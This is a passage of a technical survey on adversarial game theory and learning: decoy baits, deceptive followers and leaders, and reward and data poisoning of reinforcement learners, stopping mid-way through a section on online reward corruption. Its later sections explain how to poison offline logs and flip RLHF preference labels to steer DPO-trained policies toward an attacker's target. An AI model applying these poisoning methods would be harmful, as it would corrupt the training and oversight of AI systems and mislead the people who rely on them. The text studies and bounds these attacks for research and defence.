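Committing can help the guard when the players' interests are not exactly opposed, but it gains the guard nothing in a zero-sum game such as the patrol game. Suppose the guard has the same losses as in the patrol game, but the intruder gains 1 from an undefended A and 3 from an undefended B. Each cell lists the guard's payoff first.

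| | Intruder hits A | Intruder hits B |
|---|---|---|
| **Guard at A** | 0, 0 | −1, 3 |
| **Guard at B** | −2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If both choose at the same time, in the only equilibrium the guard protects A with probability $1/4$ and the intruder attacks A with probability $1/3$. The guard loses $2/3$ on average. If the guard announces the same mixture in advance, the intruder's expected gain is $3/4$ at either site. If the intruder then chooses B, the guard loses only $1/4$ on average.

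The standard solution, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that the follower breaks such ties in the leader's favour. The guard doesn't need that assumption here. If it stands at A with probability 0.26, the intruder expects 0.78 from B and 0.74 from A, so it attacks B and the guard loses 0.26.

### Decoys as bait

*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) treats a decoy as a change to the intruder's rewards. The intruder moves through a Markov decision process, such as a network of computers, towards targets it values. The guard, as leader, can place a bait $x(s) \ge 0$ at each of a few given states. As in policy teaching, the intruder then plans as if the bait were part of its reward, but the budget limits the total bait placed rather than the amount the intruder is expected to collect. The guard earns 1 when the intruder enters a decoy state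 and 0 otherwise.

Each choice of baits changes the intruder's best policy, so the guard has to solve one optimisation problem inside another to find the best baits. Wu, Ma and colleagues use an existing method that combines the two into a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. The program represents a policy by the expected number of times the intruder takes each action in each state, which makes both players' payoffs linear. A policy is optimal if every action the intruder uses is at least as good as the alternatives in that state. The whole-number variables record which actions the intruder may use.

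The model captures the main feature of a decoy, that the intruder cannot tell it from a real target. The guard also never has to provide the reward a decoy appears to offer. But the guard controls only how attractive the decoys look, not where the candidate sites are, and it treats losing a valuable target the same as losing a minor one. In the experiments, the game ends as soon as the intruder reaches a decoy or a real target, so the intruder cannot discover that a decoy is empty and adapt.

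### When the bait only creates a tie

Suppose the intruder can either take a route to a target worth 3 or pass a decoy on the way to a target worth 2. The guard earns 1 if the intruder passes the decoy and 0 otherwise, and it has a budget of 1 to add to the decoy's reward. Adding the full 1 makes both routes worth 3 to the intruder. Adding any less leaves the first route more attractive, so the guard earns 0. The standard program assumes that the intruder breaks the tie in the guard's favor and therefore reports a payoff of 1.

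In an ordinary Stackelberg game, the leader can often break a tie by shifting its strategy slightly, as the guard did by moving from 0.25 to 0.26. Here the leader would need a bait above 1, which the budget doesn't allow. Sometimes no bait can give the intruder a unique best response. For example, if two equally long routes lead past the same decoy to the same target, the intruder is indifferent between them whatever the bait.

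That kind of tie does the guard no harm, so Wu, Ma and colleagues do not require a unique best response. They look for baits $x$ and a policy $\pi$ that gives the guard its best payoff, such that $\pi$ remains a best response after any small change $\delta$ to the baits:

$$\pi \in \mathrm{BR}(x + \delta) \quad \text{whenever} \quad \sum_s \lvert \delta(s) \rvert \le c$$

Here $\mathrm{BR}$ is the set of the intruder's best responses, and $c > 0$ is the margin. With this margin, every best response gives the guard the same payoff. Suppose instead that some other best response visited the decoys less often than $\pi$ does. If the guard lowered every bait by the same tiny amount, the intruder would lose more under $\pi$ than under the other policy, so $\pi$ would no longer be a best response even though the change was within the margin. The margin also protects a guard that misjudges how attractive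 the baits look, as long as its total error is below $c$.

Such baits exist if and only if the guard can achieve its best payoff, when ties are broken in its favour, without using its whole budget. It can then raise every bait by the same small amount, which breaks ties in favour of the routes that visit decoys most. In the example, a budget of 1.5 lets the guard offer a bait of 1.5, with a margin of 0.5.

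This result assumes that the guard cares only about visits to the states where it can place bait. Suppose instead that it wants the intruder to pass a sensor on one of two equally good routes to a single decoy. Increasing the bait makes both routes more attractive by the same amount, so the guard cannot influence which one the intruder takes. For goals like this, Wu, Ma and colleagues require a margin for changes to the intruder's entire reward function, but do not determine when such a margin exists.

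The experiments used two grids and an attack graph, which maps the steps of a network intrusion and their chances of success. Each real target was worth 1 to the intruder, and the guard had a budget of 4. The table gives the guard's payoffs, first with ties broken in its favour and then with ties broken against it.

| Environment | Either method, best tie | Standard baits, worst tie | Robust baits, worst tie | Robust margin |
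|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 by 6 grid | 0.433 | 0.398 | 0.433 | 0.087 |
| 10 by 10 grid | 0.495 | 0.494 | 0.495 | 0.061 |
| Attack graph | 0.655 | 0.248 | 0.655 | 1.333 |

On the attack graph, unfavourable ties reduced the standard method's payoff by more than half, but on the larger grid they had little effect. The robust baits used nearly all of the budget in all three cases. On the attack graph they were 2.667 and 1.333, compared with 1.218 and 0 for the standard method. The model includes no penalty for using more of the budget, and it assumes that a decoy can look 2.7 times as valuable as the real target without arousing suspicion.

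Wu, Ma and colleagues also considered an intruder that sometimes takes inferior actions. A parameter $\tau$ sets how randomly it behaves, with $\tau = 0$ for a perfectly rational intruder. If $U^*$ is the guard's payoff against a rational intruder, robust baits guarantee it at least

$$\left(1 - \frac{2\tau \log \lvert \mathcal{A} \rvert}{b\,(1-\gamma)}\right) U^*$$

where $\lvert \mathcal{A} \rvert$ is the number of actions and $b$ is the gap between the intruder's best payoff and its next-best payoff from a deterministic policy. At $\tau = 0.01$, the robust baits earned 0.655 on the attack graph and 0.429 on the smaller grid, against 0.446 and 0.335 for the standard ones. At $\tau = 0.1$, the robust baits earned only about 0.001 on either grid. A guard that knew $\tau$ could have earned 0.194 on the larger one, so the method works for small departures from rationality but not for large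 ones. None of these tests involved an intruder that learns from experience.

### Followers that act a part

A guard can choose its best commitment only if it knows the intruder's payoffs. If it doesn't, it can try different commitments and infer the payoffs from the intruder's responses. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan et al., 2020) shows how a follower, here the intruder, can exploit this by consistently responding as if it had different payoffs.

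The intruder that gains 1 from A and 3 from B can behave as if A were worth 2 and B were worth 1, which would make the game zero-sum. The guard then learns to stand at A two-thirds of the time, which would make an intruder with those values indifferent between the sites. The real intruder attacks B and gains 2 on average, up from $3/4$, while the guard's average loss rises from $1/4$ to $2/3$.

No deception can make the guard lose more than that on average, because it can limit its loss to $2/3$ without knowing anything about the intruder. Birmpas and colleagues prove that this guarantee is the only limit. If $u^L$ is the leader's payoff, the follower can make commitment $x$ with response $j$ look like a strong Stackelberg equilibrium if and only if

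$$u^L(x,j) \ge \max_y \min_\ell u^L(y,\ell)$$

The right-hand side is the most that the leader can guarantee itself. To find the best deception, the follower solves a linear program for each response, maximising its true payoff under this constraint. In the example, the intruder can get at most 2 by hitting B and $1/3$ by hitting A, so it can't do better than pretending that the game is zero-sum. If the game really were zero-sum, the follower would gain nothing from deception, because the leader's guarantee would cap the follower's payoff at what it gets by being truthful.

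The follower also needs believable fake payoffs, because the leader might notice responses that real payoffs would not generally produce, such as answering every commitment except $x$ with whatever hurts the leader most. Birmpas and colleagues construct payoffs that produce suitable responses. The follower pretends that responses other than $j$ benefit it exactly as much as they hurt the leader, and that it prefers $j$ only at commitments where $j$ gives the leader no more than it does at $x$. In some cases the follower must also make certain other responses look unattractive at every commitment, but it can always compute the fake payoffs efficiently.

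The gain can be large relative to the truthful payoff. One example is equivalent to an employer who keeps a worker's output, worth 1, with probability $x$ and hands it over otherwise. The worker can stay home for a payoff of $\alpha$, so the employer keeps the output with probability $1-\alpha$ and the worker gets $\alpha$. If the worker behaves as if staying home were worth 1, the employer always has to hand over the output, and the worker gets 1.

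At exactly 1, however, the employer earns nothing no matter what it does, so it has no reason to choose that commitment. If the worker instead pretends that staying at home is worth 0.99, the employer has a single best commitment and the worker gets 0.99. Birmpas and colleagues prove more generally that a follower can get as close as it likes to its best payoff while leaving the leader only one equilibrium. Their proof assumes that the leader has a single best action against each response, although the employer example works without this condition.

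A leader that expects deception can plan for it. In *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019), the follower belongs to one of several types and may imitate another. The leader chooses a strategy for each type it might observe, knowing that the follower may be imitating that type. Suppose the guard knows that the intruder either has the payoffs in the table or is playing a zero-sum game. When the guard observes zero-sum behaviour, it can stand at A with probability 0.66 instead of $2/3$. A real zero-sum intruder would now hit A, so an imitator has to hit A too, for an average gain of only 0.34. The imitator would do better to reveal its true type, since the guard would then stand at A with probability 0.26 and the intruder would gain 0.78. Birmpas and colleagues expect the leader's best plan to be much harder to find when the follower can imitate any payoffs, and they leave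 the problem open.

### Leaders that mislead a learner

The leader can also be the deceiver. In *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026), the follower learns from the rewards of its own past actions instead of calculating a best response to an announced strategy. It uses the upper confidence bound rule, adding a bonus to each action's average reward and picking the action with the highest total. The bonus is larger for actions it has tried less often.

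The leader first plays so that a chosen action pays the follower well. Once that action has a high average reward, the leader switches to a strategy that is better for itself but makes the action a poor choice for the follower. Suppose the action pays 1 for 100 rounds and then 0, while an alternative always pays 0.6. Ignoring the bonuses, the action's average takes another 67 rounds to fall below 0.6. The leader changes the follower's rewards only through legal moves, without tampering with any reward signal. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* proves that this earns the leader more in total than the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, but only in games whose payoffs meet certain conditions.

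### False claims about one's own rewards

The follower in Birmpas and colleagues' work has to act consistently with its fake payoffs, but a player that only makes false claims about its payoffs can then act however it likes. *Inception* (McMahan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies the second case in two-player Markov games. The deceiver knows both players' rewards, while the victim knows its own but has only a false account of the deceiver's.

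Their example can be read as a game between a guard and an intruder. The guard earns 1 if it goes to the site that the intruder attacks. The intruder earns 5 for attacking the left site if it is undefended, and nothing for attacking the right site. A guard that knows this goes left and earns 1. If the intruder convinces the guard that it wants the right site, the guard goes right, and the intruder attacks the left site and earns 5.

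A cautious victim allows for the possibility that the account is wrong. It draws up a set of strategies that the deceiver might play and chooses the response with the best worst-case payoff. In a one-step game where the victim's payoff matrix is $A$ and the possible strategies are $y_1, \dots, y_K$ and their mixtures, it looks for a mixture $x$ that solves

$$\max_{x,\,z}\; z \quad \text{subject to} \quad z \le x^\top A\, y_k \ \text{ for all } k$$

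If the guard ignores the story, it goes to each site half the time and earns $1/2$ whatever the intruder does. This is better than believing the lie but worse than knowing the truth. The intruder still gains from knowing more than the guard, because hitting the left site earns it 2.5 on average.

The deceiver can predict the victim's reasoning. If the victim has several equally good responses, the deceiver assumes the victim will choose the one worst for the deceiver and optimises against that response. McMahan, Chen and colleagues show that this too reduces to a linear program. For a Markov game, they solve these programs at every state and step, working backwards from the end. The computation is efficient if the victim's set comes from a reasonably small number of base strategies.

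Finding the best lie is harder, because each claim changes the victim's response. McMahan, Chen and colleagues simplify the problem by considering only claimed rewards that would give the deceiver a strictly dominant strategy. A victim that believes the claim and assumes the deceiver is rational then expects that strategy, so the deceiver only has to choose which action to feign at each state and step. It can do this in polynomial time by working backwards through the game and trying each action. To support the lie, it can claim a fixed bonus for the feigned action at every state and step.

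The restriction rules out some useful lies. Suppose the guard can also stay at home for a guaranteed payoff of 0.6. If it expects the intruder at a particular site, it will go there and earn 1. It will stay at home only if it is unsure which site the intruder will choose, and a claim of a strictly dominant strategy cannot create that uncertainty. McMahan, Chen and colleagues note that their method can be extended to claims that several actions are equally good, which would work here.

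Unlike a poisoner, the deceiver does not change the victim's rewards, so the victim cannot detect the deception by checking them. But the deceiver needs to know the victim's rewards and how the victim forms its beliefs, and both players must know the transitions. The victim's policy also depends only on the current state and step, so the model does not capture learning from repeated attacks. In the example, a guard that saw the intruder hit the left site night after night would soon stop believing the story. The results are theorems, without experiments on how real learners would respond.

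### Choosing a guard's rewards in simulated networks

Researchers also train guards by reinforcement learning in simulated computer networks, sometimes called cyber gyms, and must choose the guard's own reward function. Most gyms use dense rewards, which combine many penalties and incentives for different network states and guard actions. Sparse rewards are given only in a few important situations.

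Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *Less is more?*, compared the two approaches in Yawning Titan, a simple simulator. They arranged between 2 and 50 computers in a chain. At each step, the intruder attacked the next computer with probability 0.9 and always succeeded unless a decoy stopped it. The guard could scan the network or restore a computer, and in some runs it could also place decoys. Bates and colleagues trained guards with three rewards:

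- **Sparse positive.** The guard earns 1 at each step that ends with no computer compromised.
- **Sparse negative.** It loses 1 at each step that ends with every computer compromised.
- **Dense.** It loses 1 for each computer that is compromised at the end of a step.

These rewards don't reflect an attack that the guard repairs within the same step, so Bates and colleagues also scored the network after each action. The table gives the resulting average number of compromised computers per step in the 50-computer network. They trained 25 guards for each setting and tested each guard for 1,000 episodes.

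| Order of play and guard's actions | Sparse positive | Sparse negative | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder first, no decoys | 0.90 | 19.72 | 7.68 |
| Guard first, no decoys | 12.68 | 26.48 | 8.30 |
| Intruder first, decoys | 0.90 | 22.84 | 12.53 |
| Guard first, decoys | 1.36 | 24.33 | 8.42 |

When the intruder moves first, the best possible score is 0.90, and in large networks only guards trained with the sparse positive reward achieved it. The dense reward should favour the same behaviour, restoring each computer as soon as it is compromised, so the difference seems to come from how well the guards learned rather than from which behaviour the rewards favour. The dense reward also produced the least stable training.

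A more basic flaw of the sparse negative reward is that it gives the defender no incentive to save more than one computer. A defender that saves one computer out of 50 avoids the penalty just as well as one that saves them all.

The sparse positive reward did badly when the guard moved first without decoys. The intruder attacked after the guard's move in 90 per cent of steps, so the network was rarely clean at the end of a step and the guard rarely received a reward. The dense reward gave better results in this setting for networks of 10 or more computers. Decoys largely removed the problem because they let the guard block an attack in advance.

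*Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) extended the comparison to more reward functions, another learning algorithm and a second simulator, CAGE 2. This simulator has 13 computers in three connected subnetworks and gives the guard 145 possible actions. In Yawning Titan, the reward that performed best on average across network sizes and orders of play gave 1 for a clean network and −1 for a completely compromised one. The sparse positive reward came second, followed by the two dense rewards and the sparse negative one. Bates et al. conclude that sparse rewards produce better guards if the rewards match the guard's real goal and the guard encounters them often enough. Guards trained with sparse rewards could also learn to use costly actions sparingly without an explicit penalty.

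In both studies, the intruder follows a fixed script. In CAGE 2, for instance, it uses partial knowledge of the network to take the shortest path to its target. Such an intruder has no rewards for the guard to shape, so decoys can block or delay it but cannot lure it with apparent rewards. The guard may also learn to exploit the script in ways that would fail against another intruder. Once training ends, the guard is effectively committed to its policy, and an intruder that could learn would look for the best response to it. The ranking of the rewards might therefore change if both sides were learning.

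## Poisoning the recorded data that agents learn from

In offline reinforcement learning, agents learn their policies from a fixed log of past play and cannot try an action to see what happens. Each entry in the log lists a state, the actions the agents took there, the rewards they received and the next state. A poisoner who can edit the rewards acts only once, before training. Because the poisoner changes nothing else in the log, the learners' estimates of the transitions stay the same.

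### A single learner

Researchers had already poisoned the training data of classifiers and of bandit learners, which choose repeatedly among a few options, when Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, extended the idea to reinforcement learning. Their learner averages the recorded rewards for each action in each state, estimates the transitions from the recorded frequencies, and computes the best policy as if these estimates were exact. The poisoner knows the log and the learner's method. It wants the target policy $\pi^\dagger$ to beat every alternative by a margin $\varepsilon$:

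$$Q(s, \pi^\dagger(s)) \ge Q(s,a) + \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and all } a \ne \pi^\dagger(s)$$

The Q values depend linearly on the recorded rewards, so the poisoner can find the smallest edit by convex optimisation. Ma and colleagues prove that an edit exists for every target policy, provided the log contains every action in every state at least once.

In one of their examples, there are two states, and in each the agent can stay for a reward of 1 or move to the other state for a reward of 0. The log contains each of the four state-action pairs once, and the poisoner wants the agent always to move. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the poisoner can achieve this by swapping the two rewards in each state, for a total change of 4, which is the smallest that works.

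The poisoner can estimate the cost $C$ before solving the problem. Let $\Delta$ be the largest amount by which the target falls short of the required margin in any state, $T$ the number of records, and $N_{\min}$ the number of records for the rarest combination of state and action. If the cost is the total size of the changes, then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\gamma)\,\Delta\, N_{\min} \le C \le \tfrac{1}{2}(1+\gamma)\,\Delta\, T$$

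In the example, with a discount factor of 0.9, staying forever is worth 10 and moving once is worth 9, so $\Delta$ is 2 and the bounds are 0.1 and 7.6. Both bounds are loose, but they grow with the size of the log.

A poisoner can teach some learners only certain policies. Ma and colleagues also studied a controller that assumes linear dynamics and a quadratic cost. Whatever the recorded rewards, this controller learns only policies that are optimal for some quadratic cost, so the poisoner must choose its target from those policies.

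### Why learners cannot be poisoned one at a time

With several learners, each log entry contains a joint action and a reward for every learner. *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) assumes that each learner sees the joint actions but only its own rewards. Applying the single-agent method to each learner in turn can waste the poisoner's effort, as a small game shows.

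| | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **2** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Action 1 earns each player 1 more than action 2, whatever the other player does, so a poisoner that wants both to play action 1 doesn't have to change anything. The single-agent method, however, ignores the other player and uses only the fact that action 1 earned 3 or 1 and action 2 earned 2 or 0.

Suppose the log contains (1, 2) and (2, 1) 90 times each, and (1, 1) and (2, 2) 10 times each. Action 1 then earned an average of 1.2 and action 2 an average of 1.8, because players mostly chose action 2 when the other player chose action 1. To put action 1 ahead by 0.1, the single-agent method would have to shift the averages by 0.7 over 100 records. This changes the rewards by a total of 70 per learner, or 140 for both, even though the poisoner would have got the same result without changing any rewards. If all four joint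 actions were equally common in the log, action 1 would have the higher average and the single-agent method would also leave the rewards unchanged.

The same mistake can make the poisoning fail outright. For example, a log of the prisoner's dilemma might show that both players cooperated 90 times, both defected 90 times, and each defected alone 10 times. Cooperating earned an average of 2.7 and defecting 1.3, so a poisoner who wants cooperation and considers each learner separately would see no need to edit the log. But learners who take the joint actions into account will defect, because defecting earns 1 more whatever the other player does.

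### Plausible games

A log is a sample, so a careful learner allows for error in its estimates. Let $\hat{R}_i(a)$ be player $i$'s average recorded reward for joint action $a$, and $\rho(a)$ a confidence margin that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N(a)}$, where $N(a)$ is the number of records. A one-step game is plausible if every reward lies between the known limits $-b$ and $b$ and satisfies

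$$\lvert R_i(a) - \hat{R}_i(a) \rvert \le \rho(a)$$

In a Markov game, the transition probabilities must also lie within a margin of the recorded frequencies.

Learners use this range in different ways. Some treat the averages as the true rewards. Pessimistic learners assume rewards near the bottom of the range, to avoid actions with little data, and optimistic learners assume rewards near the top. Wu and colleagues' poisoner does not need to know which kind it faces. It assumes only that each learner solves some plausible game and plays a strictly dominant strategy if it has one. It therefore makes the target a Markov-perfect dominant strategy equilibrium in every plausible game.

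In a one-step game, the lowest plausible reward for the target action must exceed the highest plausible reward for any other action by a margin $\iota$. If all the confidence margins equal $\rho$ and the limits on rewards don't bind, this means

$$\hat{R}_i(a_i^\dagger, a_{-i}) \ge \hat{R}_i(a_i, a_{-i}) + 2\rho + \iota \quad \text{for all } i,\ a_{-i} \text{ and } a_i \ne a_i^\dagger$$

The constraints are linear in the recorded rewards, so a linear program finds the smallest edit that satisfies them. This program differs from the one for an exactly known game mainly in that it includes an extra $2\rho$ and counts a change once for every record that contains it. Each learner needs only its own edited rewards to conclude that its target action is dominant.

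For a Markov game, the program works out the lowest and highest plausible Q values, starting from the last step. The uncertainty accumulates along the way, because an early Q value depends on all the later rewards and transitions. Wu and colleagues use linear programming duality to turn the worst cases over transitions into linear constraints, so the problem remains a linear program. They prove that a suitable edit exists if

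$$\iota \le 2b - (H+1)\rho$$

where $H$ is the number of steps. In a one-step game the reason is simple. The poisoner can do no better than set every reward for the target action to $b$ and every other reward to $-b$. The learners still allow for an error of $\rho$ at each end, which leaves a gap of $2b - 2\rho$.

The log must also contain every joint action at every state and step. If one is missing, some learners could assign it any reward, and no edit to the log can prevent that.

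### What more data does

More data helps the poisoner in one way and hinders it in another. Wu and colleagues prove both effects separately, and the patrol game shows them together. Suppose the log contains each of the four joint actions $N$ times with the original payoffs, and the poisoner wants the guard to stand at A and the intruder to hit B. Rewards lie between −2 and 2, $\iota$ is 0.1, and the learners use a standard 95 per cent confidence margin,

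$$\rho = 2b\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/0.05)}{N}} \approx \frac{8.37}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The poisoner edits the guard's and the intruder's rewards separately.

| Records of each joint action | Confidence margin | Smallest total change | Average change per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1.97 | Impossible | – |
| 19 | 1.92 | 300 | 1.97 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 732 | 0.92 |
| 10,000 | 0.08 | 35,349 | 0.44 |

With 18 records of each joint action, the learners are so unsure of the rewards that even the most extreme edit puts the target action ahead by only about 0.05 in the least favourable plausible game, short of the required 0.1. With 19 records of each, the poisoner can reach that margin. Beyond that, more data makes the learners trust the altered averages more, so each reward needs a smaller change, but the poisoner has more rewards to change. A large log therefore protects the learners if the poisoner is limited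 in how much it can change the rewards in total. It offers less protection if the poisoner can rewrite the whole file and worries only that large individual changes might look suspicious.

The general bound on the size of the edit has the same form. For a single step, let $D$ be the amount by which the target action falls short of the required lead, summed over every state, player and combination of the others' actions. Apart from a small correction for the reward limits, the size of the smallest edit is between $N_{\min} D$ and $N_{\max} D$, where $N_{\min}$ and $N_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest numbers of records for any joint action.

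The number of shortfalls can be enormous, because a dominant action has to be best against every combination of the others' actions. With $n$ players and $A$ actions each, there are up to $nA^{n-1}$ of them at every state and step, or 5,120 for ten players with two actions. Wu and colleagues construct logs in which the target action always earned the minimum and every other action the maximum, and prove that the cost for $S$ states is then at least

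$$N_{\min}\, H\, S\, n A^{n-1} (2b + 2\rho + \iota)$$

They attribute this worst-case exponential growth to assuming so little about the learners. The cost is zero if the target is already dominant in every plausible game.

Uncertainty about the transitions can also raise the cost. In the two-night example with sites X, Y and Z, the designer saved money by placing one bonus at Z on the second night instead of changing the first-night rewards at X and Y. That works only if the guard is confident that moving leads to Z. If the log leaves the transitions so uncertain that the next state might be completely random whatever the players do, then future rewards give no incentive in at least one plausible game. Wu and colleagues prove that the total cost is then at least the sum of the costs of poisoning each step on its own.

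### The unique Nash set

A poisoner who assumes that the learners compute a Nash equilibrium does not need dominance. Wu explains that without dominance, the attack needs less data and smaller edits, but that it is hard to say when a Nash equilibrium is unique in games that are not zero-sum. The follow-up study, *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2024), therefore covers only two-player zero-sum games.

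Its central concept is the unique Nash set of a target, the set of all games in which the target is the only Nash equilibrium. For a pure target $(i^\dagger, j^\dagger)$ in a one-step game with payoffs $R$ to the row player, a game belongs to the set if and only if

$$R_{i j^\dagger} < R_{i^\dagger j^\dagger} < R_{i^\dagger j} \quad \text{for all } i \ne i^\dagger \text{ and } j \ne j^\dagger$$

These inequalities mean that the target is a strict equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, the target is then also the only equilibrium, which strictness does not guarantee in the stag hunt. Combining players' strategies from different equilibria of a zero-sum game gives another equilibrium, so a second equilibrium would give at least one player another best response to the target, which strictness rules out. For a Markov game, the same inequalities must hold for the table of Q values at every state and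 step.

The inequalities involve only the joint actions in the target's row and column. If each player has ten actions, these are 19 of the 100 joint actions, and the log does not have to include the other 81.

Poisoning is certain to succeed exactly when every plausible game lies inside the unique Nash set. The target is then the only equilibrium a learner can find, whichever plausible game it solves, even if the two learners solve different games. If some plausible game lies outside the set, that game has an equilibrium other than the target, and a learner that solves it may not play the target.

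Wu and colleagues again use a linear program to find the smallest edit. They give each entry of the payoff or Q table its own interval, so that the plausible games form a box, and require the whole box to lie inside the unique Nash set with a margin of $\iota$. The real set of plausible games may be smaller than the box, in which case the poisoner makes a somewhat larger edit than necessary.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the target is for both players to choose rock, and the log contains one record of each joint action in which at least one player chose rock. If the learners treat the average recorded rewards as exact, the poisoner has to change only the two records in which paper met rock, so that paper loses slightly. With $\iota = 0.01$, the total change is 2.02. A cruder edit that makes rock beat everything by the maximum amount requires a total change of 4. The dominant-strategy method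 does not work with this log because it lacks four of the nine joint actions.

Wu and colleagues also compared the methods on matching pennies with random rewards. The row player's rewards averaged $1/2$ when the coins matched and $-1/2$ when they did not, and the target was for both players to choose heads.

| Records of each joint action | Unique Nash equilibrium | Dominant strategies | Crude edit |
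|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 | 2.06 | 2.12 |
| 10 | 9.09 | 18.31 | 16.08 |
| 100 | 99.47 | 198.38 | 250.46 |

Dominance appears to require twice as much change to the rewards as a Nash equilibrium, but the difference probably comes from how the two methods count changes. To install the Nash equilibrium, the poisoner raises the row player's reward for heads against tails by about 1, to just above $1/2$. The column player loses whatever the row player gains, so it no longer benefits from switching to tails. With average rewards, this one change also makes heads dominant for both players. The dominant-strategy method treats the two players' rewards as separate columns and counts a change in each. In games with more actions, dominance can actually require more change, because it also constrains the entries outside the target's row and column.

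### Why a randomised target fails

A strict pure equilibrium remains an equilibrium when the payoffs change slightly, so it can hold across a range of plausible games. The mixture in a randomised equilibrium, however, depends on the exact payoffs. In the patrol game, the guard stands at A with probability $L_A/(L_A + L_B)$, where $L_A$ and $L_B$ are its losses from undefended hits on A and B. With losses of 2 and 1, that is $2/3$. If the learners consider any $L_A$ from 1.9 to 2.1 plausible, the equilibrium probability ranges from 0.655 to 0.677, so no single mixture is the equilibrium of all these games.

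Wu and colleagues conclude that a poisoner cannot guarantee that a mixed target is the unique equilibrium if the set of plausible games has any volume. This result concerns exact targets, so a poisoner who only wants the guard at A roughly two-thirds of the time could still get that in this example, and more data would bring the mixture closer to the target. If the learners solve the game given by the averages and ignore their uncertainty, the poisoner faces the exact-game problem again, where a mixed target can be the only equilibrium.

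### Preference labels instead of rewards

Some logs contain human preferences instead of rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models, people compare two responses to the same prompt, and the training process infers from their choices which behaviour to reward. A poisoner can corrupt the inferred rewards by changing the recorded choices.

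*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) analyses preference poisoning against direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a policy to fit preference comparisons without first building a separate reward model. The poisoner can flip existing labels but cannot add or remove comparisons. It knows the data and the numerical features the learner uses to represent each response, and it tries to bring the learned policy close to a target policy with as few flips as possible.

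The learner has a log-linear policy, which chooses response $a$ to prompt $s$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\psi(s,a)^\top \theta)$, where $\psi$ lists the response's features and $\theta$ the learner's parameters. Let $\Delta\psi$ be the features of the preferred response minus those of the other, and let $z$ measure how much more strongly the current policy favours the preferred response than a reference policy does. The original label pushes the parameters along $\Delta\psi$ with strength $\beta\sigma(-z)$, where $\beta$ is a setting of the algorithm and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The flipped label pushes them the other way with strength $\beta\sigma(z)$. Since $\sigma(z) + \sigma(-z) = 1$, flipping the label subtracts $\beta\Delta\psi$ from the total push, whatever the learner's current parameters.

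To hold the learner at the target policy, the poisoner must therefore choose flips whose fixed effects together cancel the gradient of the clean-data loss at that policy. Finding the smallest such set of flips is NP-hard in general. Yang and colleagues offer two approximate methods. One uses lattice reduction, a technique for finding short combinations of vectors, and is practical only for small data sets. The other is a greedy search that repeatedly picks the comparison whose flip best cancels the remaining gradient.

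They also prove limits that hold for any method. Each feature vector has length at most 1, so a flip has an effect of length at most $2\beta$, and an exact attack needs at least

$$\frac{\lVert g \rVert}{2\beta}$$

flips. The limit is tighter if the comparisons are varied, because their effects point in different directions. For example, ten effects of length 1 could add up to 10 if they were all aligned. If the cosine of the angle between any two is at most 0.2, they add up to at most $\sqrt{28}$, or about 5.3. A data owner could use such a bound to certify that no attack with a given number of flips can reach a particular target.

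The experiments used the Stanford Human Preferences data set. In one test, Yang and colleagues took 50 comparisons, picked 7 to flip, and used the effect of those flips to define the target. The greedy method identified exactly those 7 in about 0.00014 seconds, and the lattice method did so in 0.69 seconds. The policy trained on the poisoned labels was about 0.224 away from the policy trained on clean labels, compared with about 0.012 between the recovered and intended policies in the data set's other runs.

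These tests show that the methods can recover a small attack that is known to exist, but not how many flips a poisoner would need for a harmful target it chose, or whether any number would be enough. The learner was also a log-linear policy, not a full language model. For more general policies, Yang and colleagues show that the effect of a flip usually depends on the learner's current parameters, so the poisoner can no longer add up a fixed effect for each flip.

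Part of the game-theoretic analysis also applies to a single learner. Wu and colleagues note that their linear program is easy to adapt by replacing the unique equilibrium with a unique optimal policy. The poisoner must still make the target policy best under every reward function that the learner considers plausible. The total change the poisoner must make also tends to grow with the amount of data. The DPO loss is a sum over comparisons, so doubling the data with similar comparisons roughly doubles $g$ and the minimum number of flips. Yang and colleagues cite a similar 2025 result by Nika and colleagues, which shows that a poisoner who adds comparisons instead of flipping them needs a number proportional to the size of the original data set.

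The results about dominance and the number of players do not apply here, since a single learner has nobody else's behaviour to predict. The poisoner also has less freedom, because it can only flip a label or leave it unchanged, whereas it could change a reward by any amount within set limits. The problem is therefore no longer a linear program, and some targets are out of reach. However, a randomised target is no longer an obstacle in itself. The DPO loss penalises moving away from the reference policy's parameters, which gives it a single optimum even when the policy randomises, and small errors in the data move that optimum only slightly.

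## Corrupting rewards while agents are learning

An attacker with access to the reward channel can alter rewards while the agents are still learning. In each round, the agents act and the environment produces their rewards. The attacker sees the state, actions and rewards, then decides what reward each agent will receive. The agents then update their policies. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) points out that many systems take their rewards from users, such as clicks in a recommender system or the tone of replies to a chatbot, so an ordinary user may be able to poison them. Its real-world example is Tay, a chatbot that Twitter users taught to make racist and misogynistic remarks soon after its release.

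A poisoner who corrupts rewards while agents are learning influences which actions they try next, so it can prevent most of the evidence against its goal from being generated. In a recorded log, the number of entries for each action is already fixed, and the poisoner has to outweigh them.

### Why the total cost can stay small

*Game Redesign in No-Regret Game Playing* (Ma, Wu and Zhu, 2022), which is also a chapter of Wu's dissertation, includes a version of the prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs.

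| | Stay silent | Confess |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay silent** | −2, −2 | −5, −1 |
| **Confess** | −1, −5 | −4, −4 |

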